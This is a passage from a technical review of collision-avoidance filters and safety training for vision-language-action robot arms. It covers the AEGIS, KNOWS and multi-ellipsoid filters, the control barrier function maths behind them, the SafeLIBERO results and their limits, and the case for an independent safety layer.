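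Römer and colleagues suggest a more sensitive setting when failures could injure people, which raises an alarm when either of FIPER's two signals is high. One such setting caught 93% of failures but raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs, or 241 per shift at the BMW pace. A factory would probably switch the detector off within a day. Where an error could injure someone, a permanent limit on speed or force is more practical because it doesn't require predicting which runs will fail.

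## A collision filter between the policy and the motors

A collision filter only has to predict whether the next command would bring the robot too close to an object, not whether the task will fail. The best-documented filter for VLAs is AEGIS, which a team led from Tsinghua University presented in *VLSA* in December 2025. AEGIS runs after the policy and requires no retraining. Several later filters build on its method or use its benchmark.

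### From a camera image to an ellipsoid

Suppose the robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and a milk carton stands between them. At the start of the task, AEGIS gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the one object most likely to get in the way. A second model draws a box around that object in the image. AEGIS then uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to convert the pixels in the box into points in space.

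Some of these points belong to the background or are measurement errors. AEGIS therefore discards the 20% that lie farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. Another ellipsoid, 12 by 24 by 22 centimetres, encloses the gripper. Ellipsoids are crude models of a carton and a gripper, but a computer can calculate the distance between two ellipsoids very quickly.

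### How the filter changes a command

AEGIS relies on a control barrier function, written h. Its value is positive while the robot is in a safe position, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. A simple choice is the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin. The filter then enforces the rule

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. Far from the obstacle, the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed of approach shrinks with it, and at the edge of the safe region the robot may not come any closer. If h starts out positive and the rule always holds, h never becomes negative.

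A robot receives its commands in steps, for which the rule becomes

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

If the gripper is 10 centimetres from a bottle and the margin is 4 centimetres, h is 6 centimetres. With γ = 0.2, h must be at least 4.8 centimetres after the next step, so the gripper may move at most 1.2 centimetres closer. If the policy outputs a 3-centimetre movement towards the bottle, the filter cuts it to 1.2 centimetres.

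The filter should otherwise leave the command alone, so it looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's own. If u is the requested movement and n is the direction toward the bottle (a vector of length one), the answer is

u − max(0, n·u − γh) n.

This formula removes only the excess movement toward the bottle. If the policy's command had also included 2 centimetres of sideways movement, the formula would leave that unchanged. AEGIS also adjusts rotations, so instead of using this formula it solves a small optimisation problem, which takes 0.356 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card.

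AEGIS uses α(h) = 10h per second and sends 20 commands a second, which corresponds to a γ of 0.5. With this value, the 3-centimetre request would barely pass. A higher γ lets the robot work faster near objects but leaves fewer steps to correct a wrong distance estimate.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, the team built SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with it directly in the arm's path. This makes 32 scenes, with 50 episodes each.

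| Suite | Collisions avoided, π0.5 alone | Collisions avoided, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The average episode took about 13 seconds with or without the filter. Success rose in three suites because a collision often makes the task fail, for example when a toppled obstacle ends up in front of the target. In the Long suite, success fell by eight points and episodes took longer. *VLSA* reports that a detour can take the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, and that the policy may then behave erratically.

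A collision doesn't end an episode in this test, so some successful episodes include one. From the averages alone, the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision could be as low as 36%. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran AEGIS's public code with a different model to name the obstacle, and measured this share at 49.8%, against 15.1% for π0.5 alone. In the rerun, AEGIS avoided collisions in 69.3% of episodes, almost the same as the original figure, but raised task success by 5 points instead of 10. Another laboratory has therefore reproduced the filter's main effect, though half of the episodes still included a collision, a failure or both.

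The benchmark counts an episode as a collision if the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre. This strict threshold does not explain π0.5's poor results, because Agarwal found that the unfiltered policy typically moved the obstacle by about 15 centimetres.

The team also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm, on two tasks with two obstacle placements each. They present the results as a video in which π0.5 hits the obstacles and the filtered robot avoids them, but give no counts.

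### What the guarantee assumes

*VLSA* proves that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if AEGIS has picked the right object and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper. The proof also assumes that the robot starts in a safe position and moves as the filter's equations predict. It covers only one obstacle and does not cover any part of the arm above the gripper.

Errors in perception can use up the safety margin. If the bottle in the example is really 7 centimetres away instead of 10, the filter will let the gripper come within 1 centimetre of it. If the error is more than 4 centimetres, the gripper can hit the bottle while h is still positive. On SafeLIBERO, the centres of Agarwal's fitted ellipsoids were typically off by 2.1 centimetres. The filter kept 92% of its benefit when the ellipsoid was deliberately shifted by 2.5 centimetres, and 73% when it was shifted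 by 5 centimetres, so moderate errors do limited harm.

*VLSA* attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception, but Agarwal's results suggest that perception is only part of the cause. With a filter that guarded only the gripper, the robot collided in 31.3% of episodes when the filter relied on camera images, and in 21.9% when the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position and shape. Perfect perception removed less than a third of the collisions. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well lowered the rate to 14.4%.

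The filter can only estimate where the forearm will go, because the policy commands the gripper's movement and a low-level controller chooses the joint angles that produce it. The filter also checks each command only once, then holds it for the whole step. At 20 commands a second, a hand moving toward the robot at one metre per second covers 5 centimetres between checks, which is more than the margin in the example.

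The filter also has to distinguish obstacles from objects that the robot is supposed to touch. If it guarded every object, the gripper could never pick anything up. AEGIS avoids this by guarding only the one object that its vision-language model identifies, so the robot can still knock over everything else. AEGIS probably would not have helped π0 in the Pennsylvania kitchen either, because the held bottle hit the bowl it was meant for.

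### Finding the target in the policy's attention

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses this approach. Its filter, KNOWS, treats every object as an obstacle except the one the policy is currently moving the robot toward, which it identifies from the policy's own calculations.

A VLA contains many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the output. The researchers recorded all of π0.5's heads during four episodes. A few consistently gave the most weight to the object that mattered at that moment, first the one to pick up and then the place to put it. KNOWS uses a single one of these heads. For each object i, it adds up the attention m that falls on the object over recent images, and divides by the visible area a:

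dᵢ = Σmᵢ / Σaᵢ.

Dividing by the area keeps a large object from getting the highest value just because it fills more of the image. The filter treats the object with the highest value as the target if that value is clearly above the rest. Otherwise it guards against collisions with every object, and if no safe command exists, it stops the robot.

Obstacles can also move during a task, so KNOWS updates their positions at every step. Park and colleagues added scenes to SafeLIBERO in which an obstacle moves for a second and a half. They compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS, which received the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. These are the average collision rates over the four suites:

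| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

A filter that never updates the obstacle's position is almost useless once the obstacle moves. KNOWS differs from the stand-in in both how it finds the target and how it tracks objects, so the table can't show how much the attention signal contributed. Tracking alone may account for most of the improvement.

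The extra calculations take 49.3 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 milliseconds available at 20 commands a second. The policy itself needs another 30 milliseconds per step on average, so the robot can keep up only if the two run in parallel. The researchers used two powerful graphics cards for this. They ran their main evaluation entirely in simulation.

The attention signal indicates the policy's target, which may not be the user's. If the policy reaches for the wrong white cup, KNOWS will exempt that cup from protection. A second model could help catch this error by comparing the attended object with the instruction while the arm is still too far away for its path to reveal the target. Park and colleagues did not build such a check, but they have some evidence that it could work. In 80 simulated episodes of the Long suite, attention to the correct object early in the run separated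 successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

### More of the arm, and hazards that move

Agarwal's own filter extends the AEGIS method to protect the wrist and forearm as well. It covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each with its own barrier rule, and searches for the smallest change to the command that satisfies all five rules. It does not protect the elbow or upper arm.

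To follow a moving hazard, the software tracks small patches of the camera image from frame to frame and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid to match, once every five steps. This takes about 3 milliseconds on a laptop CPU, and the barrier calculation takes 2. The method assumes the hazard moves at a constant height without turning much.

The simulated test has six conditions. The hazard stands still in one, and in the other five it moves at 5 centimetres per second, either in a circle, back and forth, or away.

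| | Hazard disturbed | Robot touched the hazard | Task success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.6% | 53.9% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| With AEGIS | 35.7% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| With five ellipsoids | 27.3% | 13.2% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The difference in the last column between AEGIS and the new filter isn't statistically significant. Both greatly reduce contact compared with the unfiltered policy, with little or no loss in overall success. However, in many episodes where a collision is prevented, the robot still fails its task, though harmlessly. On the original SafeLIBERO scenes, the share of episodes in which the robot neither disturbed the hazard nor finished its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when five ellipsoids guarded the arm.

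These hazards move only 1.25 centimetres in the quarter of a second between position updates, while a hand moving at one metre per second would cover 25 centimetres. The barrier rule also contains no term for the hazard's speed. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the filter would protect a person reaching into the arm's path.

In some positions, no command satisfies all five rules, for instance when a hazard has moved too close. The software then executes the policy's original command and logs the event. KNOWS stops the robot instead, which seems the better default for a stationary arm. The filter also guarded the wrong object in six of 624 episodes because the naming model described the hazard incorrectly.

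Agarwal also tested the filter on a real SO-101 while a person carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. Chance alone would produce a difference in contacts this large only about 1% of the time, but the person could not repeat exactly the same path in every episode, so the two sets of trials were not perfectly matched.

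### Jitter and dead ends

If a filter corrects each action separately, the arm can start to jitter, because the corrections interrupt a motion that the policy planned as a whole. Cui and colleagues therefore filter complete action chunks. Their method chooses the actions u₀, u₁ and so on that minimise

Σ|uₖ − uₖᵛˡᵃ|² + λ Σ|uₖ − uₖ₋₁|² + ρ Σξₖ,

subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now) − ξₖ at every step.

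The first term keeps the actions close to the policy's, and the second penalises abrupt changes. The slack ξ allows the filter to break the barrier rule, with a penalty set by ρ. In the bottle example, half a centimetre of slack would allow the gripper to close 1.7 centimetres instead of 1.2. Slack ensures that the optimisation always has a solution, but it means the safety margin is no longer a hard limit.

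The evidence for this filter is a single demonstration on a real robot. π0 had to move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. Without the filter, it knocked the bottle over, and with the filter, it went around the bottle. Cui and colleagues give no success or collision rates.

A filter can also leave the robot stuck. Suppose the gripper in the example is heading straight for the bottle. The permitted steps shrink from 1.2 centimetres to 0.96, then 0.77, and after ten steps the gripper is 0.64 centimetres from the margin and hardly moving. The policy keeps outputting forward commands with no sideways movement, so the closest permitted command is always a smaller step in the same direction.

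*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds detour planning to the filter. The software adds up the movements in the current chunk to predict the gripper's path. If the path enters the obstacle's ellipsoid, the software plans one detour to the left and one to the right. Each detour has a point where it leaves the original path, a point past the obstacle and a point where it rejoins the path. The software picks the better detour and adds a pull toward the next of these points to the optimisation, but the pull cannot override the barrier rule.

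Over 320 simulated episodes, collision avoidance rose from 64.7% with AEGIS to 69.1%, and success without a collision rose from 47.2% to 49.7%. The second gain is eight episodes, which could easily be chance. Results improved in the Object suite but got worse in the Goal suite, and episodes took 8% longer on average. The team reports percentages for versions with one component removed, but some don't correspond to a whole number of episodes out of 320, so they are weak evidence that each component helps. The team reports no test on a real robot.

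### Safety learned in training

A developer can instead train the policy itself to avoid collisions. The best-known example for VLAs is SafeVLA (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which adds safety constraints to reinforcement learning. In its usual form, constrained learning looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ c.

The reward measures progress on the task, the cost counts events such as collisions, and E is the average over many runs. Training typically raises the penalty for costs until the average cost falls below the limit c.

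This partly answers the objection in *VLSA* that a trained policy trades safety against its other goals. If training succeeds, the policy can't raise its success rate by causing more collisions than c allows. But the limit applies to an average. If c is 0.05 collisions per run, a policy can hit something in one run out of twenty and still satisfy the constraint. The average also covers only the scenes used in training.

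Training has advantages over a filter. A trained policy can choose a clear path from its first movement, while a filter intervenes only when the arm is already close to an obstacle, and may leave the arm stuck. The policy also needs no obstacle model or extra calculation while the robot works, and it can learn to make gentle contact when the task requires it, as in handing someone a cup.

Cui and colleagues provide evidence that such training can work, though they used demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning. They generated collision-free demonstrations in simulation with a motion planner, kept 19,664 after human screening, and fine-tuned several VLAs on them. In scenes with unfamiliar objects held by simulated human hands, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 11.7%. The same two policies collided in 60.3% and 64.0% of runs when fine-tuned on demonstrations without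 obstacles. The paper doesn't specify which scenes produced the second pair of figures, so the test conditions may have differed, but the gap is very large.

The policies had evidently learned more than a fixed detour, because π0.5 moved directly to its target when the researchers removed the obstacles in another set of scenes. But rearranging the objects in those scenes raised its collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3%. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate fell from 20.0 to 11.7%, while π0.5's fell only from 12.7 to 10.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

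### The argument for an independent filter

In a position paper without experiments, Kim and colleagues argue that no amount of training can replace a separate safety layer. Their main reason is that rare and unforeseen situations will sometimes make even a well-trained policy fail, and if safety exists only inside the policy, nothing stops an unsafe command from reaching the motors. They want a layer that every command has to pass through and that engineers can test and update separately.

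Because the filter is separate from the policy, an operator can add a new glass container to the filter's list of obstacles the same day a laboratory starts using it. Teaching the policy about the container requires new demonstrations and more training. That training may also change how the policy behaves elsewhere, so the developer has to retest the whole policy.

Kim and colleagues would pair such a filter with a check on plans, since neither is sufficient alone. The filters in this section don't yet provide the layer that Kim and colleagues call for, even for collisions. Agarwal's filter passes the original command when its optimisation has no solution, so the protection can disappear in the most difficult situations. Cui and colleagues' filter allows slack in its constraints. KNOWS takes its target from inside the policy, although Kim and colleagues advise against relying on the monitored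 system's internal signals. Hard limits therefore differ much less from learned tendencies in practice than in theory, and both have to be judged by how often the robot still hits something.

None of these studies compares a filter with a safety-trained policy in the same scenes, so the collision rates of 10% after training and 27% with a filter do not show that training works better. The trained policies were tested on scenes closely related to those in their training, while the filters were applied to a policy that had never been trained to avoid obstacles. The two benchmarks also define collisions differently. A fair experiment would test the same policy with safety training, with a filter, with both and with neither, around hazards that were absent from its training.

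The five-ellipsoid filter removed about three-quarters of π0.5's contacts with the hazard. If it did the same for a trained policy that collides in 10% of runs, the combination would collide in about 2.4%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a transparent or half-hidden object that the trained policy fails to avoid may also be one that the filter fails to locate. However, training could make up for one of the filter's weaknesses, which is that it pushes the arm into unusual positions. *VLSA* proposes adding demonstrations that start from those positions, so that the policy learns to finish the task from there.

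A collision filter is already worth adding to any policy, even one trained for safety, if the arm works around fragile objects that a depth camera can measure. The filter adds a few milliseconds per step and prevents most contacts. These results do not justify removing the barrier between a fast industrial arm and the people around it.
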